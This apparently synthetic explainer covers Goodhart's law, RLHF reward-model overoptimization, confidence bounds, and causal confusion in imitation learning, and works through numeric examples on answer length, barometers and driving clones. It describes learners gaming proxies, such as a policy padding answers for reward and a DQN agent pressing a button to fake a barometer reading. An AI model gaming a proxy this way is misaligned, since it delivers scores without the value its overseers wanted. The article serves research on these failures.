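# Why statistical confidence bounds cannot detect a causally mistaken proxy

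## What does it mean to optimize a proxy pessimistically?

A proxy is a measurable or learned score that people or machines optimize in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. An ordinary optimizer picks the option with the highest estimated score, while a pessimistic optimizer subtracts a margin for statistical uncertainty from each estimate, which gives a lower confidence bound, and picks the option with the highest bound. This guards against estimates that are high only because they are based on too little data, and researchers have applied it to the learned scores used to train language models. A proxy can also mislead because it has the wrong kind of causal connection to the goal, and a margin computed from the same data then stays small even though the estimate is wrong.

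A school wants its students to know the subject and uses exam scores as a proxy for that knowledge. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) observe in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that knowledge and exam results normally go together, but that students with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises their scores without improving their understanding. The tendency of a measure to stop measuring well once it becomes a target is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Karwowski and colleagues also optimized simulated agents against proxy rewards in small artificial environments such as grid worlds. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the optimization grew stronger.

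### Reward models and how they are optimized

In language models, the usual proxy is a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for the answer's quality. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

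The preferences are mostly comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. To turn choices into scores, developers rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give it in this form, where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x:

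P(people prefer a to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means finding the function r that makes people's recorded choices most probable, which is the r that maximizes the average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all recorded comparisons. This average depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. If r is a weighted sum of features of the answer, the fit reduces to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Any feature that helps predict the choices can receive weight, whatever the reason for the correlation.

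There are two common ways of optimizing against the finished reward model. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score; the language model itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it. In that setting researchers call the language model a policy, written π(y | x), the probability of producing answer y to prompt x, and they adjust it to maximize

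average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π_ref is the policy before optimization, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The KL penalty keeps the new policy near the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgments, which were too expensive, and trained smaller proxies on its labels. Under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose with optimization and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the starting policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, only about 5.9 for a thousand samples. In the reinforcement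 learning runs, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting policy, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Neither method, in its plain form, accounts for how well the data support a given score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) identifies this as what standard RLHF lacks. Standard RLHF maximizes a reward estimated from a finite number of comparisons as though it were the true reward.

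### What a confidence interval covers

The standard way to express that kind of doubt is a confidence interval, a range of values computed from a sample. If an analyst drew many samples from the same distribution and computed a 95 percent confidence interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value of the target quantity. For the average of n independent measurements with standard deviation s, the interval extends roughly 1.96 · s/√n on either side of the sample average, where s/√n is the standard error.

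The coverage holds for a quantity of the sampled distribution, such as its mean or the difference between two scores within it. It also holds only if the procedure's assumptions do, including those about how the analyst drew the sample and what form the model takes. Liu and colleagues describe the classical version for reward models. With many comparisons, the fitted parameters are normally distributed around the true ones, with a spread that shrinks as 1/√n, and the analyst computes the interval from that distribution. "True" here means true within the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues add that real preference data fit these assumptions imperfectly, since annotators differ from one another and developers often choose the next comparison based on earlier ones.

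### Estimate minus penalty

A pessimistic optimizer replaces the estimated score of each option by

pessimistic score = estimate − λ · uncertainty

where λ is a number, zero or larger, that sets the degree of caution. If the uncertainty term is a standard error, the result is a lower confidence bound, and with λ = 1.645 the true value lies above it in 95 percent of samples.

Suppose a cook compares two recipes using tasters' scores from 0 to 10, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. Recipe A averages 7.0 across ten tasters, and recipe B averages 6.5 across a thousand. The true means, which the cook doesn't know, are 6.0 for A and 6.5 for B, so A's ten tasters happened to be generous.

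| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 10 | 1,000 |
| True mean | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Estimated mean | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Standard error | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Estimate minus 2 standard errors | 5.74 | 6.37 |

Comparing lower bounds leads the cook to choose B, whereas comparing estimates would have led to A and lost half a point. A single recipe has only about a 6 percent chance of being overestimated this much, but an optimizer searches over many options. Among twenty recipes that all have a true mean of 6.0 and ten tasters each, the chance that at least one reaches an average of 7.0 is about 69 percent, and a search for the highest average will find that one. Comparing lower bounds can also reject the better recipe, as it would have if A's true mean had been 7.0. In either case, more tasting would show which recipe is better. After a thousand marks for A, its standard error would also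 be 0.06, and its average would lie close to its true mean.

The same calculation works for reward models when a standard error is available. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes a pessimistic best-of-N that keeps the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, and proves that the loss relative to the best available answer shrinks as 1/√n. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead constructs a confidence region around the fitted reward parameters and optimizes the policy for the worst parameters inside it.

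Large neural networks rarely come with usable standard errors, so developers often train an ensemble of reward models for the same task and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. Suppose five models score one answer 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, and all five score a second answer 6. The averages, 7 and 6, favor the first answer. But its scores have a sample variance of 5, and subtracting λ = 0.5 times that variance lowers its pessimistic score to 4.5, below the second answer's 6. A stricter rule uses the lowest score each answer receives, 3 and 6, and also favors the second answer.

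Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are cases of one formula, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where E averages over the possible values of the reward r. The formula gives the lowest average reward an imagined adversary could produce by changing the distribution of r, with a penalty added for departing from the distribution the analyst believes in. When β is very large, the penalty prevents any real departure and the formula returns the plain average; as β approaches zero, it returns the minimum. For a normal distribution, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues also point out that the result depends heavily on the uncertainty term. A variance computed from five models has a relative error of about 71 percent, and the variance penalty helps only if the spread follows the real uncertainty.

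The term can also come from a novelty score, which measures how far an input lies from the training examples, for instance by its distance from the nearest ones in the network's internal representation. The penalty then grows as the optimizer leaves the support, the range of inputs that the training data covers.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Whether any of these penalties helps depends on why the proxy fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, choosing options with a high proxy value also favors options whose error happens to be high, so the goal falls short of the proxy. In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the optimizer's own action breaks that relation. In the adversarial variant,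 another agent with different aims exploits the optimization of the proxy.

Pessimism was designed for the regressional variant when the error comes from a limited sample, as it does for recipe A. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant apparently the easiest to beat and suggests "just use Bayes", which here leads to the same choice as the lower bound. If the cook knows that the true means of such recipes center on 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, Bayes' rule lowers A's estimate from 7.0 to 6.38 and B's only from 6.5 to 6.49. When the uncertainty term comes from ensembles or novelty scores, pessimism can also help with extremal failures, provided that the term rises outside the support. The causal variant depends on how an option got its score, which the formula does not take into account.

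### Observing and intervening

A barometer shows the difference. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings storms. Pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other. Suppose that pressure is low on 20 percent of days, that storms follow on 70 percent of those days and on 5 percent of the rest, and that the needle tracks the pressure exactly. Someone who wants dry weather for a picnic and waits for a high reading will meet a storm 5 percent of the time:

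P(storm | reading = high) = 0.05

Now suppose that the same person takes hold of the needle and pushes it up. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The notation do(X = x) marks it off from merely observing that X has the value x. Pushing the needle leaves the pressure alone, so storms come as often as they do on an average day:

P(storm | do(reading = high)) = 0.2 · 0.70 + 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.18

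A barometer reading can help someone choose a day with good weather, but pushing the needle does not change the weather. Garrabrant made the general point in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post that preceded his joint paper with Manheim: causal Goodhart disappears if one only samples cases with a high proxy value and does not cause the high value. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures like pushing the needle "metric manipulation". A proxy is causally mistaken when the optimizer's own changes to the proxy's inputs break the link between proxy and goal seen in the data.

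Gao and colleagues apply the distinction to reward models, using answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length, a policy that writes ever longer answers fails in the extremal way. If length and quality correlate because informative answers tend to be long, then informativeness is the common cause, like air pressure in the barometer example, and a policy can add words without adding information. Best-of-N is closer to waiting for a good day, because it picks among answers that the policy would have produced anyway, and a longer one may well be more informative. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, so it can make answers longer without making them more informative, which is like pushing the barometer's needle.

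The margin of error calculated from the weather log does not reflect the causal failure. With ten thousand days of records, the 95 percent interval for the storm rate on days with a high reading would be about 4.5 to 5.5 percent, but the storm rate when someone pushes the needle up is 18 percent.

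## Why does more data make the wrong estimate more certain?

A longer weather log would make the estimated storm rate at high barometer readings more precise, but it would give no information about the storm rate after someone pushes the needle. The same happens in a model with three variables, which is simple enough that we can calculate how far a lower confidence bound is from the true value.

### A model with hidden effort

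Suppose that a team collects written answers and records the length L of each one and its value V to readers. The writer also put some effort E into the answer, which the team has no way of recording. All three numbers are deviations from an average, so L = 0 means ordinary length, and one unit of length might be a hundred words. The answers come about like this:

E = a standard normal variable

L = E + noise

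V = 2E − 0.2L + noise

Each noise term is independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Writers who try harder write longer and better answers. But extra length takes up readers' time, so at a fixed level of effort, each additional unit of length lowers an answer's value by 0.2.

The team fits a straight line that predicts V from L. Effort and noise contribute equally to the variation in length, so answers of length L have an average effort of L/2. With enough data, the line approaches

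mean(V | L) = 2 · L/2 − 0.2L = 0.8L

The fitted slope is 0.8, but the causal slope is −0.2. The difference of 1.0 comes from effort, which rises with length in the data.

Now an optimizer considers making answers 2 units longer than usual. This is an ordinary length. It lies about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and roughly 8 percent of the recorded answers are longer, so a penalty for leaving the support would hardly apply. The line predicts a mean value of 1.6. But setting the length replaces the equation for L with L = 2 and leaves the other two equations as they were, so effort stays at its average of 0:

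mean(V | L = 2) = 1.6

mean(V | do(L = 2)) = 2 · 0 − 0.2 · 2 = −0.4

The margin of error follows from the usual formula for a fitted line. Values scatter around the line with a variance of 3, of which 2 comes from variation in effort that length does not predict and 1 from noise. In a typical sample of n answers, the standard error of the predicted mean at L = 2 is √(3/n · (1 + 2²/2)) = 3/√n.

| Answers in the sample | Standard error | Lower end of the 95% interval | Distance above the true −0.4 |
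|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.54 | 1.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 1.59 | 1.99 |

As the sample grows, the lower bound rises toward 1.6 and away from the true value of −0.4. A pessimistic optimizer that compares L = 2 with L = 0 will choose the longer answers at every sample size in the table, since the bound at L = 0 always lies below 0. With only eight answers, the same formula would put the lower bound at −0.48, and the interval would include the true value only because it would be wide enough to include almost any value someone might propose.

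Subtracting a larger multiple of the standard error doesn't solve this either. To get from 1.6 to −0.4, the optimizer would have to subtract 6.7 standard errors with a hundred answers and 67 with ten thousand, so any fixed multiple λ becomes too small once there is enough data.

The team calculated correctly. The interval covers the mean value of answers that happened to have length 2, and that mean is 1.6. *Causal Inference*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon's statistics department, illustrates the confusion with a mother who notices that tall children read better than short ones. She stretches her small child on a device until he is tall and finds that his reading has not improved. Measuring more children would have given her a better estimate of how well tall children read, but it would also have made her more confident that stretching would work.

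### Two worlds with the same data

It may seem that a better statistical method could find the mistake in the recorded lengths and values. To see why it can't, imagine a different world in which hidden effort plays no role and longer answers really are better:

L = a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 2

V = 0.8L + noise with variance 3

We can call this the length world, and the original model the effort world. In both, L has variance 2, V has variance 4.28, and their covariance is 1.6. Both variables have mean 0 and are jointly normal, so the two worlds produce the same distribution of lengths and values. Slopes, residual plots and scores on held-out answers will therefore match, apart from sampling variation. Yet setting L = 2 gives a mean value of −0.4 in the effort world and 1.6 in the length world.

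Any procedure that uses recorded lengths and values to compute a 95 percent lower bound for the effect of setting L = 2 must return −0.4 or less in at least 95 percent of samples to be valid in the effort world. Samples in the length world have the same distribution, so the procedure must also return −0.4 or less at least 95 percent of the time there, even though the true mean is 1.6. An optimizer that relies on this bound will leave answers at their ordinary length, which has a mean value of 0 in both worlds. It avoids the loss in the effort world but misses a gain of 1.6 in the length world.

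The lecture notes prove the general version. For a variable X that is either 0 or 1, they define the causal effect as the mean outcome if everyone had X = 1 minus the mean outcome if everyone had X = 0. They note that it is easy to construct two distributions with different causal effects but the same distribution of recorded data. Therefore, no estimator comes reliably close to the causal effect in all such cases, however large the sample.

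Bayes' rule does not help to choose between the length world and the effort world, because it updates the odds of two hypotheses by comparing how probable each makes the data, and every possible dataset is equally probable under both. Someone who starts out thinking that the length world is three times as likely as the effort world will still think so after a million answers, whereas more measurements could outweigh a prior about the two recipes.

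The effort world is also far from the worst case. If effort explained 98 percent of the variance in length and had a much stronger effect on value, the causal slope could be as low as about −7.8 with the same joint distribution of L and V. The lowest possible slope falls without limit as stronger hidden causes are allowed, so a finite lower bound that holds in all these worlds requires an assumption about how strong hidden causes can be. *Causal Inference* likewise concludes that for observational data with unrestricted hidden causes, a confidence interval for the size of the effect is infinite at any sample size.

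### Other causal structures

A hidden common cause is only one way a correlation can mislead an optimizer. In *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that a model that learns from data without accounting for their causal structure ends up with a proxy that diverges from the goal. They distinguish three structures: the classic confounder, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a cascade adapted from earlier work. Each contains a true goal, a proxy, covariates (the recorded features the model learns from) and, where needed, hidden variables.

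The effort world is confounded in this sense. The goal is V, the proxy is the fitted score 0.8L, the covariate is L, and effort is the hidden variable that affects both length and value.

The arrow between value and length can also run the other way. On a help forum, a good answer may attract requests for more detail, and the writer then extends it. Suppose that V is normal with variance 4.28 and that L = 0.374V + noise with variance 1.40. Up to rounding, lengths and values again have the same joint distribution as in the effort world. Setting the length now has no effect on value, since length is only a consequence of it:

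| World | What produces the correlation | mean(V \| L = 2) | mean(V \| do(L = 2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort world | Effort raises both length and value | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Length world | Length raises value | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Forum world | Value raises length | 1.6 | 0 |

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a related case, which they call an intermediary intervention. The goal affects an intermediate variable, which affects the metric, and someone who wants to improve the metric changes the intermediate variable directly. In the forum world, that variable is the number of requests for detail. A writer who invents such requests and answers them will produce longer answers that are no more valuable.

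*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that the problem is general and not limited to the normal distributions in these examples. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the paper sorts questions into three layers: what one can expect after seeing something, what would happen after doing something, and what would have happened had someone acted differently. Its Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that data from one layer almost always leave questions at higher layers open. "Almost always" means that the causal models that are exceptions form a set of measure zero, just as a single point on a dartboard has zero area. Neither more computing time nor more data can make up for information from the wrong layer. Partial knowledge of the causal structure can make up for it, and much of the researchers' work is about which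 kinds of knowledge are enough.

### Estimation error and failure of identification

The error in the effort world has two parts. Writing b for the team's estimate at L = 2,

b − (−0.4) = (b − 1.6) + 2.0

The term in parentheses is estimation error, the difference between the estimate from the sample and the estimate that unlimited data of the same kind would give. Its size is typically 3/√n. The 2.0 would remain even with unlimited data. Statisticians call a causal quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the analyst's assumptions, would determine its value. The effect of setting L = 2 is not identified from lengths and values alone, and confidence intervals describe only the estimation error.

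The lecture notes give an example in which the estimate is wrong but its standard error is zero. Four people take vitamins and are healthy, and four do not take them and are unhealthy. The observed difference in the rate of good health is 1, the largest possible. Because health does not vary within either group, the usual standard error is exactly zero. But the notes stipulate that each person would have been just as healthy or unhealthy with the opposite choice, so the true effect is 0. The observed difference arises because the healthy people happened to be the ones who chose vitamins.

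*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) makes the same separation for offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns how to act from records of someone else's decisions. In its medical example, a physician takes a patient's appearance into account but doesn't record it. The paper divides the variance of a predicted outcome into three terms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to fit the model. "Delphic" uncertainty, a term the paper introduces, is the variance across causal models that all reproduce the recorded data but predict different results for a new way of acting.

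We can apply their division to the length example by giving the effort world and the length world equal weight. The two predictions for setting L = 2 are −0.4 and 1.6, so the variance between worlds is 1.0. The epistemic variance is 9/n, which is 0.09 for a hundred answers and 0.0009 for ten thousand. An analyst who reports only the epistemic variance will seem a hundred times as certain with the larger sample, although the variance between worlds is still 1.0. Pace and colleagues stress that the variance between worlds remains even with infinite data and no randomness in the environment. They illustrate it with two worlds that match the same records but disagree about which action is best. The worlds in the length example also disagree in this way, since answers should get shorter in the effort world and longer in the length world.

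Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts failures of proxies along similar lines, by whether the mistake concerns the causal structure, the functions that connect the variables, or the randomness. More data of the same kind can correct many mistakes about functions and randomness if the model is flexible enough, but the three worlds in the table above differ in structure.

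If the team recorded effort, E, for each answer and fitted V to both L and E, the coefficient on length would approach the correct −0.2 as the sample grew, and an ordinary confidence interval would narrow around it. A rough measurement of effort helps much less. Suppose the team instead records the time each writer spent, and this equals E plus noise as large as the noise in length. Fitting V to length and time gives a length coefficient of about 0.47, which is closer to the truth than 0.8 but still has the wrong sign. A larger sample would again make the team surer of it. *Causal Inference* recommends treating such adjusted estimates as crude approximations at best, because researchers are very unlikely to have measured every relevant confounder. It adds that choosing what to measure requires knowledge of the subject, which the data do not supply.

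### Picking long answers and padding short ones

The slope of 0.8 is a good guide for someone who only chooses among existing answers. Answers 2 units longer than average have an average effort of 1, so their mean value is 2 · 1 − 0.4 = 1.6, which matches the line exactly. Best-of-N sampling can work this way. If someone draws ten answers from the effort world and keeps the longest, its length averages about 2.18 and its value about 1.74, which also matches the line. Length slightly lowers each answer's value, but choosing longer answers also selects for effort, which raises value by more.

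A policy that pads its answers by 2 units gets the same predicted score as one that raises effort by 2, because both make answers 2 units longer on average. The true mean value is −0.4 for padding and 2 · 2 − 0.4 = 3.6 for effort. Since the fitted score doesn't favor effort over padding, if padding is easier to learn, reinforcement learning will tend to find it first.

Raising effort is what Manheim and Garrabrant call an intervention on a shared cause, and they point out that it also breaks the proxy, even when it serves the goal. Once every answer has the same high effort, the remaining differences in length are noise and longer answers are slightly worse, so selecting further for length would lower the value. They also note that the correlation can collapse even if the optimizer has misunderstood nothing, because its own action changes the relationship.

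Much of the mathematical work on Goodhart's law deals with selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, represent optimization as restricting attention to cases in which the proxy M exceeds a threshold m and then raising m. They write M as the goal G plus a discrepancy. For the case in which goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, they derive

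mean(G | M > m) ≈ (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m for large m

where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the discrepancy, and c their covariance. With length as the proxy and value as the goal, the effort world has a = 4.28, b = 3.08 and c = −2.68, so the factor is 1.6/2 = 0.8. Raising the threshold thus raises the average value without limit. The correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining cases still goes to zero, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign" Goodhart. Nothing in the calculation is wrong, but it describes someone who keeps only the longest answers. Someone who makes answers longer loses 0.2 for each unit, and the formula for selection cannot show that loss because it depends only on the joint distribution of M and G.

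Selection is not always safe either. In another of their examples, the goal has an exponential distribution and the discrepancy has a much heavier tail, with large discrepancies more likely where the goal is small. Extreme proxy values come almost entirely from the discrepancy, so as the selection threshold rises, the average goal among the selected cases falls toward zero, its minimum. This failure results from the tails of the distribution and happens without anyone setting a variable.

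### When the hidden cause belongs to the prompt

Choosing the longest answer works in the effort world because effort varies among the available answers. Now suppose that effort depends only on the prompt. Some questions interest everyone who answers them and draw long, careful replies, while others get short, careless ones. If the team has rated one answer for each prompt, its data have the same distribution as before, and it again finds a slope of 0.8.

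Best-of-N also fails this time. All ten answers to a given prompt share the same effort, so the longest differs from the others only by noise. On average, it is 1.54 units longer than the typical answer. The fitted score predicts a gain of 1.23 from choosing it, but the actual result is a loss of 0.31.

Gao and colleagues expected no gain in quality from selecting for length when the two merely share a cause. In this model, that holds when the shared cause is the same for all candidates and fails when it varies among them. They also expected the causal variant to look much like the regressional one in their experiments, but the two can differ. Choosing a higher proxy value still improves the true score on average in the regressional example they analyze, but lowers it from the start in the prompt example. Manheim and Garrabrant compare selection at a fixed value of the shared cause to an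 extremal failure, because the relationship among the candidates differs from the one in the whole dataset.

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, which gives some protection here because anything that adds equally to both scores cancels out. If effort depends only on the prompt and influences value as in this model, the comparisons give the correct slope of −0.2. The danger is greater for scores fitted to separate ratings of answers to different prompts. Effort that varies between answers to the same prompt doesn't cancel, even in comparisons. If two such answers come from the original effort world and one is 2 units longer, the longer one has the higher value 74 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to people's choices between such pairs would learn to favor length.

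### Setting the length at random

An experiment can distinguish the effort world from the length world. The team takes 1,000 answers and, by the toss of a coin, sets the length of each to either 0 or 2, whatever its writer's effort. The coin has no connection with effort, so about 500 answers end up in each group with the same average effort. In the effort world, value now varies within each group with variance 5, because effort contributes 4 and noise contributes 1. The difference between the group means has a standard error of √(5/500 + 5/500) = 0.14, and the typical result is

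−0.4 ± 0.28

In the length world, the same experiment gives about 1.6 ± 0.21. Pessimistic optimization then correctly rejects the longer answers in the effort world and accepts them in the length world. The experimental interval is wider than the 1.6 ± 0.19 from 1,000 passively recorded answers, but with more data it narrows around the causal effect. *Causal Inference* proves that random assignment makes the observed difference between groups equal to the causal effect, so ordinary confidence sets are valid for that effect again, as long as both groups receive a reasonable share of the cases.

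The experiment measures the effect of the particular kind of lengthening the team used, so a result from padding answers with repetition may not carry over to a policy that adds examples. The team must also record which lengths it set, because otherwise experimental and ordinary answers get mixed together.

A simulation in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) suggests how much this can matter, even for a learner that constantly intervenes. A dog wants to go for a walk, preferably in the sun and without its coat. It can look at a barometer that is right 90 percent of the time, or press a button that sets the reading to high without affecting the weather. The dog loses one point each time it waits or presses the button. Going out without a coat earns 8 points in the sun and loses 8 in the rain, while wearing a coat in the rain earns 4.

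Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each on a version in which the air pressure is hidden and changes at random from one period to the next. The best strategy is to wait for the barometer to read high by itself. A2C, which learns only from its current policy's behavior, found that strategy in all ten runs and earned an average of 4.15 points. DQN, which learns from stored past experience, earned 2.05. In all ten runs, it pressed the button whenever the reading was low, then went out without a coat. Ashton had trained DQN on 100,000 episodes and A2C on 20,000. When the pressure was visible, DQN stopped pressing the button and found the best strategy.

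Ashton hypothesizes that this happened because DQN's stored experience did not include earlier actions. High readings caused by the weather looked the same as high readings caused by the button, so the good walks that followed weather-driven readings also raised the estimated value of button-driven ones. He suggests that adding past actions and observations to the algorithm's input might solve the problem.

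## Can a learner pass every held-out test and still have the cause wrong?

Ashton noticed DQN's mistake because the simulation kept score of the dog's walks. Developers usually check a learner before that stage with a held-out test, in which they train it on part of the data and measure how well it predicts the rest. This exposes a learner that has only memorized its examples, but not a misleading correlation that runs through all the data, because the held-out part contains the same correlation. In experiments on imitation and on rewards learned from comparisons, learners scored very well on such tests and then failed at the task. Many of these failures also involved rare or missing examples, and more data sometimes reduces that part of the problem.

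### The brake light

In behavioral cloning, the simplest way to imitate an expert, a developer records what the expert saw and did at each moment, then trains a policy to predict the action from the observation. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two policies that learn to drive this way. One receives a camera image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the policy with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The other policy has learned to brake when the light is on, and because the light is an effect of braking, it stays off until something else makes the car brake.

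In the recordings, P(driver brakes | light = on) is close to 1. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would still respond to the road, so P(driver brakes | do(light = on)) would equal the ordinary rate of braking. Under mild assumptions, de Haan and colleagues prove that a model can correctly predict the effects of all such interventions only if it has the right causal graph, which here means the right list of inputs that influence the expert.

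A held-out test can favor the wrong policy, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the driver in the recordings switches between throttle and brake once every 50 frames on average. A policy that reads the driver's last action off the dashboard and repeats it will predict 98 percent of frames correctly. Suppose another policy watches the road and predicts 97 percent correctly. With 10,000 held-out frames, treated as independent, the 95 percent intervals are 97.7 to 98.3 percent for the first policy and 96.7 to 97.3 percent for the second. Comparing lower bounds therefore picks the policy that repeats the last action, and more frames would make that choice look even safer. But on the road, the last action comes from the policy instead of the driver, so if the car starts on the throttle, this policy never brakes.

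### More information and worse driving

De Haan and colleagues looked for the effect in five standard tasks. These were MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The expert in each task was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers cloned each expert twice, using the same network architecture and demonstrations. One clone's input included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a digit in a corner of the screen. The other clone received random noise in place of the number or, in the Atari games, the ordinary screen.

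All the clones reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the clones without the previous action approached the expert's reward. The clones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone given the digit had lower held-out loss but also earned lower reward when it played.

The researchers added this misleading input on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how often such inputs arise naturally. For a more natural case, they reproduce 2019 results by Wang and colleagues from the nearly photorealistic video game Grand Theft Auto V. Wang and colleagues trained two policies on overhead views and also gave one of them the car's recent path, which reveals much about the driver's recent actions.

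| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history had a better test result than the one without, but about half the distance and nearly twice the collisions. Collisions varied so widely that this row alone would be weak evidence. But De Haan and colleagues note that two other groups had also found that history made cloned driving policies worse, though none of the groups had attributed this to a causal mistake.

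### Copying the last action

A year later, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the most common form of this failure the copycat problem. They expected it when an expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the last action from what it observes. Two successive camera frames are enough, since they show whether the car is moving. A driver who waits at a red light and then pulls away produces a long run of "brake" followed by a long run of "throttle". A policy that learned to repeat the last action would be wrong only once in this sequence, when the light turns green, but in actual driving it would wait at the light forever.

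Wen and colleagues tested for copying by measuring how well a small network could predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. They used six simulated robots and gave each clone two successive observations. For the humanoid, the mean squared error was 0.693 with the expert's actions and 0.018 with the clone's. The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six robots, and the clones whose actions were the most predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn the least reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. With some clones, a running robot never started to move.

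Removing everything about the last action from the network's internal representation would also remove useful information, since the last action and the right next action are usually the same. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the last action from that representation and the correct next action. They then trained the policy to make this prediction harder. Because the second network already receives the next action, this training penalizes the policy only for keeping information specific to the last action, not information the two actions share. The method improved performance on various tasks without further querying the expert or interacting with the environment.

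### Trying out one policy for each causal graph

De Haan and colleagues wanted a remedy that works when nobody knows which input is misleading. They first tried to identify it from the demonstrations. In the MountainCar data, they measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the misleading input carried 0.654. Once they accounted for the previous state and action, these values fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits. A standard causal discovery algorithm would therefore classify none of the three inputs as a cause of the expert's action. The previous state and action fully determine the car's position and speed, so the real causes add no further information about the action.

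Their remedy therefore relies on interventions. It has three steps:

1. List the candidate graphs. Each of n inputs either influences the expert or does not, so there are 2^n possibilities. MountainCar with the previous action has three inputs and eight graphs.
2. Train one network for all of them. In each training step, a random mask sets some inputs to zero, and the network receives both the masked inputs and the mask. Afterwards, any mask turns the network into the policy for the corresponding graph.
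3. Choose a mask by experiment. In one version, the learner runs a policy for a whole episode, records the total reward and repeats this with other masks. A linear regression estimates how much each input adds to the reward or takes away from it, and the next masks favor the inputs that help. In the other version, the researchers collect situations in which the policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and keep the mask whose policy agrees best with the answers.

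In the car example, the regression would give the brake light a negative weight, because policies that use it crash more often. The regression also keeps the search manageable. For Pong, the researchers compressed each image into 30 numbers, which allows about a billion possible graphs, but the regression needs only one weight per number, plus a constant.

On MountainCar and Hopper, running policies for tens of episodes recovered most of the lost reward, and the method identified the correct causes. On Pong and UpNDown, the method matched clones that had never seen the digit, provided those clones also worked from compressed images. When the researchers varied the parts of the Pong image that the method had labeled irrelevant, the digit changed while the ball and paddles stayed the same.

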